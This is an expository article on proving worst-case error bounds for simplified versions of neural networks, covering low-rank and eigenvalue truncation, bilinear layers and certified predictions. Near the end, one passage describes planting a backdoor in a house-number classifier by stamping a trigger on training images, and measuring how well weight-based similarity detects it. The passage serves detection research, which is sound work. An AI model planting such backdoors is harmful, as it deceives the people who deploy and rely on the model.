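# Worst-case error bounds for simplified versions of trained neural networks

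## What a worst-case error bound says about a simplified network

A worst-case error bound is a limit on how much a simplified version of a neural network can differ from the original on any input in a stated set. Engineers need such bounds when they shrink a network to run on a phone or in a vehicle. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what computation a trained network performs, need them because they often replace part of a network with simpler mathematics and then reason about the replacement. Both groups rely mostly on tests. Teuber, Kleine Büning and colleagues (2021) noted in *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* that most compression techniques have only empirical evidence of correctness, without a formal proof.

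### Networks and their surrogates

A network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to the total. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves other totals unchanged. A whole layer computes h(Wx + b), where x is the list of inputs, W the matrix of weights, b the list of biases and h the activation function. Training sets W and b in every layer, and they don't change afterwards.

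The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest logit, and the margin is the gap between that logit and the next highest. A language model likewise produces one logit for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary.

A surrogate is a simpler function that stands in for a trained network or for one of its parts. Four kinds matter here:

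- A truncated eigendecomposition, which suits bilinear layers. Such a layer multiplies two linear maps of its input entry by entry, so each output is a quadratic function of the input. A symmetric matrix describes each quadratic function, and the surrogate keeps only a few of that matrix's eigenvectors.
- A low-rank matrix, which replaces W with a matrix that responds to fewer independent directions of input.
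- A pruned subnetwork. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as a subgraph of the network's computation, a "circuit", and hold everything outside it at constant values such as zero or an average.
- A polynomial in place of the activation function. The natural candidate is the minimax polynomial, the one whose largest error on a given interval is smallest among all polynomials of its degree.

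Rounding the weights to fewer bits is closely related to all four, and much of the theory comes from research on rounding.

### The largest error and the numbers on either side of it

The worst-case error of a surrogate g for a network f is the supremum of ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ over all x in the input domain D, the set of inputs that a claim covers. Here ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ is the length of the difference between the two outputs, and the supremum is the smallest number that no error exceeds. If f and g are continuous and D is closed and bounded, some input attains the supremum, so it is also the maximum.

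The domain normally has to be bounded because otherwise the error can grow without limit. On input x, a linear layer W and its surrogate W′ differ by (W − W′)x, which doubles whenever x doubles. Šíma and Vidnerová, in *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, make the same observation about rounded ReLU networks and therefore restrict each input to the interval from 0 to 1, which fits pixel brightness. The error grows faster when a polynomial replaces ReLU, because any polynomial of degree two or more eventually diverges from ReLU faster than a straight line would. Other authors use all vectors of length at most r, or small balls around chosen images. Token sequences of a fixed length form a finite set, and if the set is small enough, one can test every sequence. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a tiny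 transformer (the architecture behind current language models) on every sequence of four numbers between 0 and 63, about 16.8 million of them.

For most networks nobody can compute the worst-case error itself. Teuber and colleagues proved that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within a given distance of each other on a shared domain is coNP-complete, and Šíma and Vidnerová proved that finding the largest rounding error is NP-hard even with two layers. In practice this means that every known exact method can need time exponential in the size of the network. What remains is to trap the unknown number between two that people can compute:

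largest error on a sample ≤ worst-case error ≤ sound bound

A sound bound is a number proven to be at least as large as the worst-case error. It is tight if it is close to that error, and exact if the error on some input in the domain equals it. A sound bound can still be vacuous, meaning that it is too large to rule out anything of interest.

A small network adapted from one that Šíma and Vidnerová use shows how testing on a sample can underestimate the worst-case error. The network computes f(x) = R(x − R(2x − 1)) for x from 0 to 1, where R is ReLU. Up to x = ½, the inner neuron outputs zero and f(x) = x; beyond that, f(x) = 1 − x. Setting the output neuron's incoming weights to zero gives the surrogate g(x) = 0, whose error is f(x). At the test inputs 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1, the errors are 0, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. The largest error on this sample is therefore 0.2, while the worst-case error over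 the whole interval is 0.5, at x = ½.

The method that takes the least computation to get the sound bound is to propagate ranges of values through the network. Since x lies between 0 and 1, the inner neuron's output does too, so the final neuron receives at most 1 − 0 = 1. The resulting bound is 1, twice the true worst-case error, because the calculation allows x to equal 1 while the inner neuron outputs 0, which no single input can produce. The bound is also vacuous, because any two functions with values between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1.

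Searching for bad inputs raises the left end of the chain, and a better proof lowers the right end. A search that starts at x = 0.2 and keeps moving x in whichever direction increases the error stops at x = ½, where the error is 0.5. The proof splits the domain at ½. On the left half, the inner neuron always outputs zero, so the final neuron receives x, which is at most 0.5. On the right half, the inner neuron outputs exactly 2x − 1, so the final neuron receives x − (2x − 1) = 1 − x, which is also at most 0.5. Simplifying the formula before taking its range keeps the link between the two terms, which the quicker method ignored. The search and the proof both give 0.5, so the bound is exact. A search that stopped at an error of 0.3 would not have ruled out larger errors, just as the bound of 1 is not evidence that any input produces an error that large.

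A worst-case error bound can be much larger than the true error, depending on how it is proved. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares a small network with an identical copy of itself, so the true difference is zero on every input. Bounding the two outputs separately and subtracting gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference. Following the difference itself from layer to layer gives a range of 0 to 0, which proves the copies equal. A surrogate usually shares most of its structure with the original, and methods that ignore this give looser bounds.

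### One matrix, where the answer is exact

For a single linear layer, the worst-case error can be computed exactly. Let E = W − W′ be the error matrix; a bias common to both layers cancels. The operator norm of E is the largest factor by which E can stretch a vector, the maximum of ‖Ev‖/‖v‖ over all nonzero v. The worst-case error over all inputs of length at most r is therefore r times this norm. For a linear map, the operator norm is also the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function can increase the distance between two inputs. Errors can grow with depth because these factors multiply from layer to layer.

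Any matrix A has a singular value decomposition, which writes it as a sum of terms σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. The vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, the uᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors in the output space, and the σᵢ, called the singular values, are positive numbers in decreasing order. The matrix sends vᵢ to σᵢuᵢ, so it stretches vᵢ by a factor of σᵢ. It turns the unit sphere into an ellipsoid whose half-axes have lengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on, so its operator norm is σ₁. The rank of A is the number of terms. Keeping only the first k terms gives a matrix Aₖ of rank k, and the singular values left out are called the spectral tail.

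The Eckart–Young theorem states that Aₖ has an operator-norm error of σₖ₊₁, the next singular value, and that no other matrix of rank at most k has a smaller error. Tulsiani (2025), in *Mathematical Toolkit*, gives a short proof. The difference A − Aₖ has only the singular values from σₖ₊₁ onward, so it stretches any vector by at most σₖ₊₁, and it stretches vₖ₊₁ by exactly that factor. The error of Aₖ is therefore σₖ₊₁. Any matrix B of rank at most k acting on n inputs sends a subspace of at least n − k dimensions to zero. The directions v₁ to vₖ₊₁ span k + 1 dimensions. Since the two dimensions add up to more than n, the two subspaces share some nonzero vector z. B sends z to zero, while A stretches it by at least σₖ₊₁, so the error of B is at least σₖ₊₁.

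For the matrix A with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), the eigenvalues of AᵀA are 45 and 5. The singular values of A are their square roots, about 6.71 and 2.24, with input directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The best rank-one surrogate A₁ has rows (1.5, 1.5) and (4.5, 4.5). On the input (1, 1), both matrices return (3, 9), so the error is zero. On (1, −1)/√2, A returns a vector of length 2.24 and A₁ returns zero, so the error attains the bound. Deleting the top row of A is a more obvious simplification and also gives a rank-one matrix, but its operator-norm error is 3, attained at (1, 0).

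Many papers instead report the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries or, equivalently, of the squared singular values. Truncation is optimal in this norm too, and *Low Rank Approximation* (Oveis Gharan, 2025) shows that the squared error is then the sum of the squares of all the discarded singular values. For inputs of length r in uniformly random directions in n dimensions, the mean squared error is r² times the squared Frobenius norm of E, divided by n. The Frobenius norm therefore measures average error rather than the error in the worst direction, which the operator norm measures. If truncation discards 100 singular values of 0.1 each, the error has Frobenius norm 1 and operator norm 0.1.

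### Average error, error on every input, and the same prediction

Real data do not point in random directions, which makes an average understate the worst case even more. Suppose the two inputs to the matrix above nearly always have similar values, and a typical data point is (1, 0.9). The original returns (3, 8.5), and the surrogate's error is 0.16, which is under two per cent of the output. Among inputs of the same length, the worst-case error is about 3.0, some nineteen times larger, and there the surrogate misses the entire output. A report of small average error on this data would be true but would not reveal that worst case.

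Small average error is nonetheless the usual standard. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats explanations of a network as surrogate models and measures their fidelity by the expected error over a distribution of questions about the network. This measure is reasonable for inputs that are common in the distribution, but it does not show how large the error is on rare inputs or on inputs that arrive after the distribution has changed.

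A claim of small error on every input is much stronger. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, define two networks as ε-equivalent if their outputs differ by less than ε for all x in the domain. They also define Top-1 equivalence, which requires the same predicted class on every input. Neither implies the other. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten changes its outputs a lot but leaves every prediction the same, while an error of 0.01 in each of two logits, 2.00 and 1.99, can reverse their order. An error bound therefore guarantees the same prediction only where the top logit's lead is too large for errors within the bound to reverse. The two properties also call for different proof methods. In the paper's tests, tracking the difference between the networks made proofs of ε-equivalence considerably faster but did not help with Top-1 equivalence.

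Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *SimCert* that requiring a bound to hold for every input is too strict. A good compressed network can fail because of a single unusual input, and the failure doesn't show whether the network deviates on 0.5% of inputs or 10%. They instead certify that the error stays within ε on at least a stated share of the domain, measured by volume. This seems sensible for choosing between compressed models. But volume is an awkward measure for a whole image domain, because recognizable images fill almost none of the space of possible pixel values. A surrogate could be accurate on 99% of that space and wrong on every photograph. Li and colleagues measure their results in boxes around reference inputs, which avoids much of this problem, but the guarantees then hold only within those boxes.

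Interpretability researchers often want more than a local claim. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) distinguishes local surrogates, which match a model near one input, from global ones, which are meant to match it across the domain but may smooth away distinct regimes. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, uses the strictest standard for a global match and calls a surrogate g "faithful" only if g(x) equals the model's output at every x in the domain. An exact match is possible for ensembles of decision trees, where the "born-again trees" algorithm finds a smallest single tree that reproduces the ensemble. A truncated matrix can never meet the survey's standard, because any nonzero singular value it discards produces an error on some input.

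A surrogate of this sort can therefore describe a neural network globally only to within a tolerance. The description needs a domain that covers every input for which anyone will rely on it, and a sound error bound over that whole domain that is small compared with the output differences that matter. By this test, A₁ describes A poorly on the unit ball, with an error of 2.24 against outputs of length at most 6.71. It describes A well on a domain restricted to inputs near the line through (1, 1). The survey allows such restrictions, for instance to regions where data are dense. They are often the only way to get a useful bound, but the description then holds only in those regions. Outside them, *Context-Adaptive Inference* recommends flagging where the global surrogate is unreliable.

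## Truncating the eigendecomposition of a bilinear layer

A bilinear layer is nonlinear, yet a single eigenvalue gives the worst-case error of its truncated surrogate exactly, much as a singular value does for a matrix. On input x, the layer computes

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx),

where ⊙ stands for the entrywise product. The design is a stripped-down gated linear unit. Most current language models use gated units in their multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a transformer that process each token's vector separately. A gated unit sends one of the two maps through an activation function before multiplying, and a bilinear layer leaves that function out.

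Leaving out the gate's elementwise nonlinearity raises the loss only slightly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained six-layer language models of roughly 30 million parameters on simple short stories. After the same number of passes through the data, the bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, against 1.321 for SwiGLU, a widely used gated unit. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336 respectively.

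### From two linear maps to one symmetric matrix

Let w and v be the rows of W and V that produce one entry of g(x). That entry equals (w·x)(v·x) = xᵀ(wvᵀ)x. The matrix wvᵀ has wᵢvⱼ in row i and column j, which is the layer's weight on the product xᵢxⱼ. Pearce and colleagues call wvᵀ an interaction matrix.

A single entry is rarely of interest by itself. The logit of a class, for example, is a weighted sum of all the entries. To read the layer along an output direction u means to compute u·g(x), and the interaction matrices then add up with the same weights:

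u·g(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = Σₐ uₐwₐvₐᵀ.

If a further matrix P maps the products to the layer's output, Pᵀu takes the place of u.

This Q is usually not symmetric, but only its symmetric part affects the output. Any square matrix Q is the sum of a symmetric part, (Q + Qᵀ)/2, and an antisymmetric part, A = (Q − Qᵀ)/2, for which Aᵀ = −A. Since xᵀAx is a single number, it equals its own transpose, xᵀAᵀx, which is −xᵀAx, so it must be zero. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) conclude in *When Are Two Networks the Same?* that two layers with different weights compute the same function whenever their symmetric parts agree. From here on, Q means the symmetric part.

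A tight bound requires first replacing the matrix wvᵀ with its symmetric part. If w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), the output is x₁x₂. The matrix wvᵀ has a single 1 in its top right corner and an operator norm of 1, which gives a bound of 1 on the unit disc. Its symmetric part has ½ in both off-diagonal entries and eigenvalues ½ and −½, which gives a bound of ½. This is the exact maximum of |x₁x₂| on the unit disc, so the bound from wvᵀ is twice as large as necessary.

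By the spectral theorem, a real symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ and perpendicular eigenvectors q₁, …, qₙ of length one. In that basis,

xᵀQx = λ₁(q₁·x)² + λ₂(q₂·x)² + … + λₙ(qₙ·x)².

Each eigenvector contributes to the output separately, raising or lowering it according to the sign of its eigenvalue. In the small example, x₁x₂ becomes ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)². An input that resembles qᵢ has the same effect as one that resembles −qᵢ, because the terms are squared. An input that overlaps equally with the positive and negative entries of qᵢ has almost no effect through that eigenvector.

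### The largest discarded eigenvalue is the error

Number the eigenvalues by magnitude, largest first, and let the surrogate keep the first k terms. The error, layer minus surrogate, is the sum of the remaining ones:

e(x) = λₖ₊₁(qₖ₊₁·x)² + … + λₙ(qₙ·x)².

The squares (qᵢ·x)² over all n eigenvectors add up to ‖x‖², by Pythagoras, so those in the tail add up to at most ‖x‖². Each of them multiplies an eigenvalue of magnitude at most |λₖ₊₁|. Hence

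|e(x)| ≤ |λₖ₊₁|·‖x‖².

At x = r·qₖ₊₁, every other square is zero and the error is λₖ₊₁r². The worst-case error over all inputs of length at most r is therefore exactly |λₖ₊₁|r².

No symmetric matrix of rank at most k gives a smaller worst-case error than the truncation. This follows directly from the Eckart–Young theorem, because the largest value of |xᵀEx| on the unit ball equals the operator norm of E when E is symmetric. The restriction to symmetric matrices matters because the number of eigenvectors needed can exceed the number of neurons. For example, the neuron x₁x₂ is one product of two linear maps, but its symmetric matrix has rank two, and dropping either eigenvector produces an error of up to ½.

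The signs in the tail give a finer statement. Write λ₊ for the largest discarded eigenvalue, or zero if none is positive, and λ₋ for the smallest, or zero if none is negative. The same argument, applied to the positive and negative terms separately, gives

λ₋r² ≤ e(x) ≤ λ₊r²,

and some input in the ball attains each end.

If Q = diag(4, −1, 0.2), the layer computes 4x₁² − x₂² + 0.2x₃², and keeping one eigenvector gives the surrogate 4x₁². On the unit ball, the error −x₂² + 0.2x₃² ranges from −1 at (0, 1, 0) to 0.2 at (0, 0, 1). The maximum absolute error is therefore 1, which equals the proved bound. If the data consist of points like (0.9, 0.3, 0.3), the measured error is much smaller. At that point the layer returns 3.168 and the surrogate returns 3.24, a difference of 0.072, or about two per cent. The surrogate also can never return a negative number, although the layer can.

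The two-sided form is useful when only errors in one direction matter. Here the layer can fall below the surrogate by up to 1 but can exceed it by at most 0.2. Subtracting the constant 0.4 from the surrogate moves the error range from [−1, 0.2] to [−0.6, 0.6], which cuts the worst-case error from 1 to 0.6. However, this introduces errors at inputs where the surrogate was exact, including x = 0.

Two looser bounds are common. The first is the sum of the magnitudes of the discarded eigenvalues. It is loose because it counts the full length of x along every discarded eigenvector at once, which is impossible when the eigenvectors are perpendicular. The second is the Frobenius norm of the discarded part. In the example, the three bounds are close, with 1 for the largest discarded eigenvalue, 1.02 for the Frobenius norm and 1.2 for the sum. They differ much more when truncation drops many eigenvalues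 of similar magnitude. If it drops 500 eigenvalues of 0.01 each, the exact worst-case error on the unit ball is 0.01, the Frobenius bound is 0.22 and the sum is 5.

The Frobenius bound has the practical advantage that it can be computed without the discarded eigenvalues, by subtracting the squares of the kept eigenvalues from the sum of the squared entries of Q. This takes little extra computation for a large layer in which a program has found only the top few eigenvectors. But finding one more eigenvalue is usually easy, and it makes the bound exact.

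### Larger inputs, boxes and biases

The bound grows with the square of the radius. On the ball of radius 2, the error in the example runs from −4 to 0.8. The layer's largest output grows at the same rate, so the ratio of the worst-case error to the largest output is |λₖ₊₁|/|λ₁| at every radius. This ratio, one quarter in the example, is a reasonable first measure of the surrogate's quality. The radius matters when a later step has a fixed scale, such as a decision threshold.

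Many practical input domains are boxes, which are harder to handle than balls. For example, images with pixels between 0 and 1 form a box. Suppose first that truncation drops one eigenvector q with eigenvalue λ, and that every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1. Then (q·x)² is largest at the corner whose signs match those of q, where it equals the square of the sum of the magnitudes of q's entries. This maximum ranges from 1, when q points along an axis, to n, when all its entries have the same magnitude. The smallest ball around the box has radius √n and gives the bound n|λ|, which is exact when q's entries have equal magnitude and n times too large when q points along an axis.

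Each discarded eigenvector has its own worst corner of the input box, so adding up the separate maxima gives a sound but usually loose bound. If all the discarded eigenvalues are positive, the true maximum lies at some corner, but a box of 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ corners, and no efficient shortcut is known that works in general. *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) notes that optimizing a quadratic over the intersection of a ball and a box is NP-hard, because a small enough box fits inside the ball, and optimizing over the box alone is already NP-hard. *Trust Region Subproblem with a Fixed Number of Additional Linear Inequality Constraints* (2013) shows that the problem can be solved in polynomial time for a ball cut by a fixed number of flat faces. Once the faces outnumber the dimensions, as they do for a box with its 2n faces in n dimensions, the problem can encode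 the search for the largest set of unconnected points in a graph.

These results concern the hardest matrices, and a particular trained layer may be easy. In the diagonal example, the eigenvectors lie along the axes, so the error on the cube from −1 to 1 still ranges from −1 to 0.2, while using the surrounding ball gives a looser range of −3 to 0.6. For matrices without this structure, one option is branch and bound, which *Sound and Complete Verification of Polynomial Networks* (2022) applies to networks built from polynomials. The algorithm splits the box in half along its widest side. For each piece, it computes the function's value at an input found by gradient descent and a lower bound from a simpler function that lies below the original. It discards every piece whose lower bound is above the lowest value found so far and splits the rest. Applying this algorithm to both e(x) and −e(x)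 would bound the worst-case error as tightly as desired, but it could take exponentially many splits.

Biases loosen the bound in a different way. A layer with biases b and c computes (Wx + b) ⊙ (Vx + c). Pearce and colleagues expand this product and show that the biases add a linear term and a constant to the quadratic term. If we append a 1 to the input, so that x′ = [x, 1], and append b to W and c to V as extra columns, we get an equivalent bilinear layer without biases. The derivation then applies to x′, whose squared length is ‖x‖² + 1, so the bound becomes |λₖ₊₁|(r² + 1).

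This bound is sound but in general no longer exact, because the last coordinate of x′ always equals 1 and the worst direction may have a different value there. Consider a single neuron that computes (2x + 1)(2x − 1) = 4x² − 1. Its symmetric matrix on [x, 1] is diag(4, −1). If the surrogate keeps only the first eigenvector, it computes 4x², and the error is −1 for every x. The bound is 2 for x between −1 and 1, and 101 for x between −10 and 10.

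The easier of two ways to recover an exact answer is to keep the linear and constant terms in full and truncate only the purely quadratic block. The error is then a quadratic form in x alone, and the bound |λₖ₊₁|r² holds exactly, where λₖ₊₁ is now an eigenvalue of that block. The surrogate must store one extra vector and one extra number.

The alternative is to keep the truncation of the extended matrix and maximize its error, e(x) = xᵀEx + 2p·x + s, exactly. Optimizing such a function over a ball is the trust region subproblem, a standard step in numerical optimization. *Sublinear-Time Quadratic Minimization via Spectral Decomposition of Matrices* (2018) notes that polynomial-time methods for it exist even though the problem is not convex. If the maximum lies on the surface of the ball, the gradient there points along x, so Ex + p = μx for some number μ. In the eigenbasis of E, each coordinate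 of x is then the matching coordinate of p divided by μ minus the corresponding eigenvalue. As μ rises above the largest eigenvalue, x gets shorter, so a search over one number finds the μ at which x has length r. The case where p has no component along the top eigenvector needs separate treatment. Repeating the search on −e(x) gives the other end of the error range.

### Spectra and accuracy in trained image classifiers

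How useful the bound is for a trained network depends on how quickly the eigenvalues fall. Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers on MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing in the same format). Each classifier had a linear embedding of the pixels, one bilinear layer and a linear head that produced ten logits. For each class, they used the head's weights as the direction u and decomposed the resulting matrix.

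Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were non-negligible. Of the 512 eigenvectors for the digit 5, the two with the largest positive eigenvalues detect the horizontal top stroke in slightly different places, and the next two detect the bottom part. Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues detect shapes that count against a 5, such as an upward curve at the top right. On Fashion-MNIST, the leading eigenvectors respond to particular edges, such as the gap between trouser legs. Retraining from a different random start gave nearly the same leading eigenvector, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9.

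The researchers then kept only the few largest eigenvalues per digit, and accuracy on MNIST dropped by about 0.01%. Earlier the same year, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) had reported in *Weight-based Decomposition* that accuracy dropped by less than 1% with ten eigenvectors per digit, and that the drop shrank exponentially as they kept more.

On a test set of 10,000 images, 0.01% is a single image. This is strong evidence that the surrogate classifies ordinary digits about as well as the network does, but weaker evidence that their outputs match closely. An error affects accuracy only when it changes which logit is highest, so truncation could shift every logit noticeably without changing accuracy. The test images also don't cover the whole domain. Without regularization (training measures that discourage overfitting), the leading eigenvectors focused on certain outlying pixels, where digits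 almost never have ink. Pearce and colleagues exploited this by using the weights to construct a pattern that touched only pixels active in less than 1% of the images. Adding the pattern to images lowered the model's accuracy more than adding a random rearrangement of it did. In another model, truncation could discard an eigenvector of this sort. Test accuracy would not reveal it, but |λₖ₊₁| takes it into account.

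One of their case studies also shows why truncation should keep the eigenvalues with the largest magnitude, whatever their sign. For a badly drawn 5, the positive terms for 5, 6 and 8 were about equally large. The network classified the digit correctly because the negative terms suppressed 5 much less than the other two. A surrogate without negative eigenvalues would have scored all three about equally.

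In these classifiers, the bilinear layer's input is the embedded image, so the eigenvalues of Q bound the error over a ball of embedded images, not a ball in pixel space. If M is the embedding matrix and R is the discarded part of Q, the error for an image z is zᵀ(MᵀRM)z. The eigenvalue of MᵀRM with the largest magnitude therefore gives the exact worst-case error over a ball of images. Multiplying |λₖ₊₁| by the squared operator norm of M is quicker and also gives a valid bound, but that bound can be much larger because truncation may not affect the direction that M stretches most.

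Training choices affect the tail. Pearce and colleagues measured the effective number of eigenvalues by squaring the sum of their magnitudes and dividing by the sum of their squares, which gives n for n equal eigenvalues. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, reduced this number and can push much of the long tail to zero. Their findings on adding noise to the inputs are inconsistent. In the main text they write that more noise gives a spectrum of lower rank, but in the appendix they report that it increases the number of important eigenvectors. The effective number is only a rough guide to the error bound, which depends on the largest discarded eigenvalue.

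The clearest case of a short spectrum comes from a puzzle for interpretability researchers, in which a network had to answer "true" if an image resembled a certain picture of a 1 or its photographic negative, and "false" otherwise. Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear version with biases and decomposed the difference between the two logits. They found one large positive eigenvalue, whose eigenvector was enough to solve the task, and the other eigenvalues were close to zero. A rank-one surrogate for such a network has a small worst-case error as well as a small average error. Most trained layers are unlikely to be this simple, because this task is close to computing an image's squared similarity to one picture, which is what a single eigenvector computes.

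### Correlations in language models

The useful output directions are less obvious in a language model, so Pearce and colleagues took them from sparse autoencoders. These are auxiliary networks that learn to express a layer's activity as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are called features. Pearce and colleagues examined three bilinear transformers, one trained on short stories and two on web text, the largest with 335 million parameters. For each feature, they compared the actual activation with the value computed from the top eigenvectors alone.

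With one eigenvector the correlation averaged about 0.65, and with two it exceeded 0.75 for most features. In one example, which the paper describes as cherry-picked, a feature activates when a word such as "not" appears in a context that favours negative words, and it shifts the model's prediction towards positive words. The feature's spectrum has two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and their eigenvectors together gave a correlation of 0.66 with its activation.

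These correlations are even further from an error bound than the accuracy figures are. A correlation of 0.75 leaves 44% of the variance unexplained. Correlation also ignores scale, so a surrogate that always returned twice the right value would have a perfect correlation. Most importantly, Pearce and colleagues included only inputs on which the feature was active. They explain that correlations are generally lower on other inputs because noise dominates there. This choice is defensible for studying what makes a feature respond strongly, but it excludes inputs on which the surrogate might show a feature as active when it isn't, and a worst-case bound has to cover those too.

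The results also depend on the dictionary. The researchers trained five autoencoders on the same layer, each for twice as long as the one before. From the shortest run to the longest, the mean correlation with two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, while the reconstruction error only fell from 0.17 to 0.15. The layer's weights stayed the same, and only the directions u changed. The spectral-tail bound holds for every u, but a small tail for one set of directions does not guarantee a small tail for another. The autoencoders also keep only the 30 highest feature scores for each token and set the others to zero. The bound limits the error in the score, but even a tiny error can move a feature into or out of the top 30.

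Pearce and colleagues suggest in their discussion that "we could plausibly prove bounds on a layer's outputs" from the weights that a circuit leaves out, but they don't claim to have proved any. The argument above proves such a bound for a single layer and a fixed direction. The circuit doesn't have to consist of eigenvectors. If someone keeps a hand-picked set of interactions instead, the remainder is another symmetric matrix, and the exact worst-case error is again r² times its largest absolute eigenvalue. The worst-case error for a real model is still missing. Reporting it would take one eigendecomposition per direction and a stated radius, and would show whether the features with high correlations also have small tails. A certified prediction would need the same calculation on the difference between two classes' matrices.

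### More than one layer

Later work has extended the decomposition, but not the exact bound, to deeper networks. *Weight-based Decomposition* already includes the direct extension, which decomposes the second of two layers and then uses each resulting eigenvector as an output direction for the first. This produces a tree in which the number of eigenvectors grows as the width of the model to the power of its depth. Two layers of width 300 give up to 90,000 eigenvectors per class. According to the paper, the method is unlikely to scale to large models without improvement.

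The bound is harder to compute for two stacked bilinear layers. They compute polynomials of degree four, and with enough neurons they can compute any form of that degree, because the first layer can form all products of two inputs and the second can multiply those products in pairs. *Benign cubic and quartic forms on the sphere* (2026) collects several reasons why optimizing such forms over a sphere is NP-hard. One is that a suitable quartic encodes the size of the largest fully connected group in a graph. An eigendecomposition solves the quadratic case, but there is probably no similarly efficient method for the general quartic case.

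Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, get around this by bounding the change in the network's coefficients, which is easier. They treat a stack of bilinear layers as one tensor, a large array of coefficients that acts on many copies of the input. Their algorithm first rewrites every layer except the last with orthonormal weights, moving whatever remains into the next layer. For each connection between layers, it then keeps the directions that contribute most to the whole network and drops the others. It divides the allowed error among all the occurrences of these connections in the unfolded network, of which there are 15 for three layers. This guarantees, from the weights alone, that the truncated network's coefficients differ from the original ones by at most a chosen fraction ε in the Frobenius norm.

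On a three-layer classifier for photographs of house numbers, with a test accuracy of about 85%, this method removed about 70% of the hidden dimensions without losing accuracy. Decomposing each layer separately would have missed most of the low-dimensional structure. It gave effective dimensions between 83 and 229 at the four connections, while the new method gave between 2 and 13.

Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work, but their guarantee does imply a bound on the outputs. Three layers use eight copies of the extended input [x, 1], so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the error in the logits is at most ε times the norm of the coefficients times (r² + 1)⁴. The last factor is 16 at radius 1 and 625 at radius 2. This bound is sound but probably very loose. The Frobenius norm already overstates the error of one layer with a long tail, and to reach the bound here, the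 input would have to line up with an enormous tensor of errors in all eight copies at once.

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also compare whole networks by their weights, but their score is an average over inputs. It is the cosine similarity between two networks' outputs on Gaussian inputs, which they compute in closed form for stacks of bilinear layers. A score of exactly 1 means that one network is a positive multiple of the other on every input, but networks that score just below 1 can still differ greatly on some inputs. For example, the layer diag(4, −1, 0.2) and its rank-one surrogate score 0.97, although at (0, 1, 0) the layer outputs −1 and the surrogate outputs 0.

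A similarity measure that averages over all directions can still detect changes that barely show up on clean data. The same researchers planted a backdoor in a house-number classifier by stamping a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelling those images as nines. The trigger worked 96% of the time, while accuracy on clean test images stayed at 81%. To test how well a measure detected the change, they took the average similarity within the groups of versions from before and after the attack, and subtracted the average similarity between the two groups. The gap was 0.09 when they compared outputs on clean images, 0.24 with their weight-based score, and 0.43 when they restricted that score to the output for the digit nine. Comparing outputs on stamped images gave 0.62, but that requires knowing the trigger.

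Worst-case guarantees exist for other parts of a transformer. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) certify properties of attention, such as which tokens receive the most attention, over a bounded neighbourhood of an input. They do not cover truncated bilinear layers.

All of this applies only to networks without an activation function in the gate. If the gate has one, no matrix Q reproduces the layer, as the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains. The survey adds that gated units with activations remain the default in deployed models. Pearce and colleagues converted one such model, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion parameters, by gradually flattening its activation function into a straight line during 400 million tokens of further training. The loss ended up about 0.05 higher than in a copy trained further without the change,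 so the survey's claim that a bilinear layer requires training from scratch seems too strong. The bound would be exact for each layer of the converted model, but it would not cover the difference between that model and the original. The same limitation applies to *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025), which replaces ordinary MLPs with quadratic approximations.

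## From a bound on output scores to a certified prediction

An error bound on the logits determines how large the surrogate's margin must be to guarantee that the network predicts the same class.

Suppose each surrogate logit gᵢ stays within ε of the network's logit fᵢ over the whole domain. For an input x, let i be the surrogate's top class and j any other class. Then fᵢ(x) is at least gᵢ(x) − ε and fⱼ(x) is at most gⱼ(x) + ε, so

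fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) ≥ gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x) − 2ε.

If the surrogate's margin exceeds 2ε, the right-hand side is positive for every j, and the network predicts i too. We can apply this 2ε rule without running the network on x, using only the surrogate's logits and ε, which is computed in advance from the weights.

### Bounding the difference between two logits

The 2ε rule makes room for an input on which the surrogate puts logit i too high by ε and logit j too low by ε. Often no such input exists. The pairwise rule therefore bounds the error in each logit difference directly:

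eᵢⱼ(x) = [fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)] − [gᵢ(x) − gⱼ(x)].

Let δᵢⱼ ≥ 0 be such that eᵢⱼ(x) ≥ −δᵢⱼ everywhere on the domain. If the surrogate's lead of i over j exceeds δᵢⱼ for every other class j, the network predicts i. Positive errors are harmless because they widen the lead. The smallest valid δᵢⱼ is at most 2ε, so the pairwise rule with the smallest δᵢⱼ certifies every input that the 2ε rule does.

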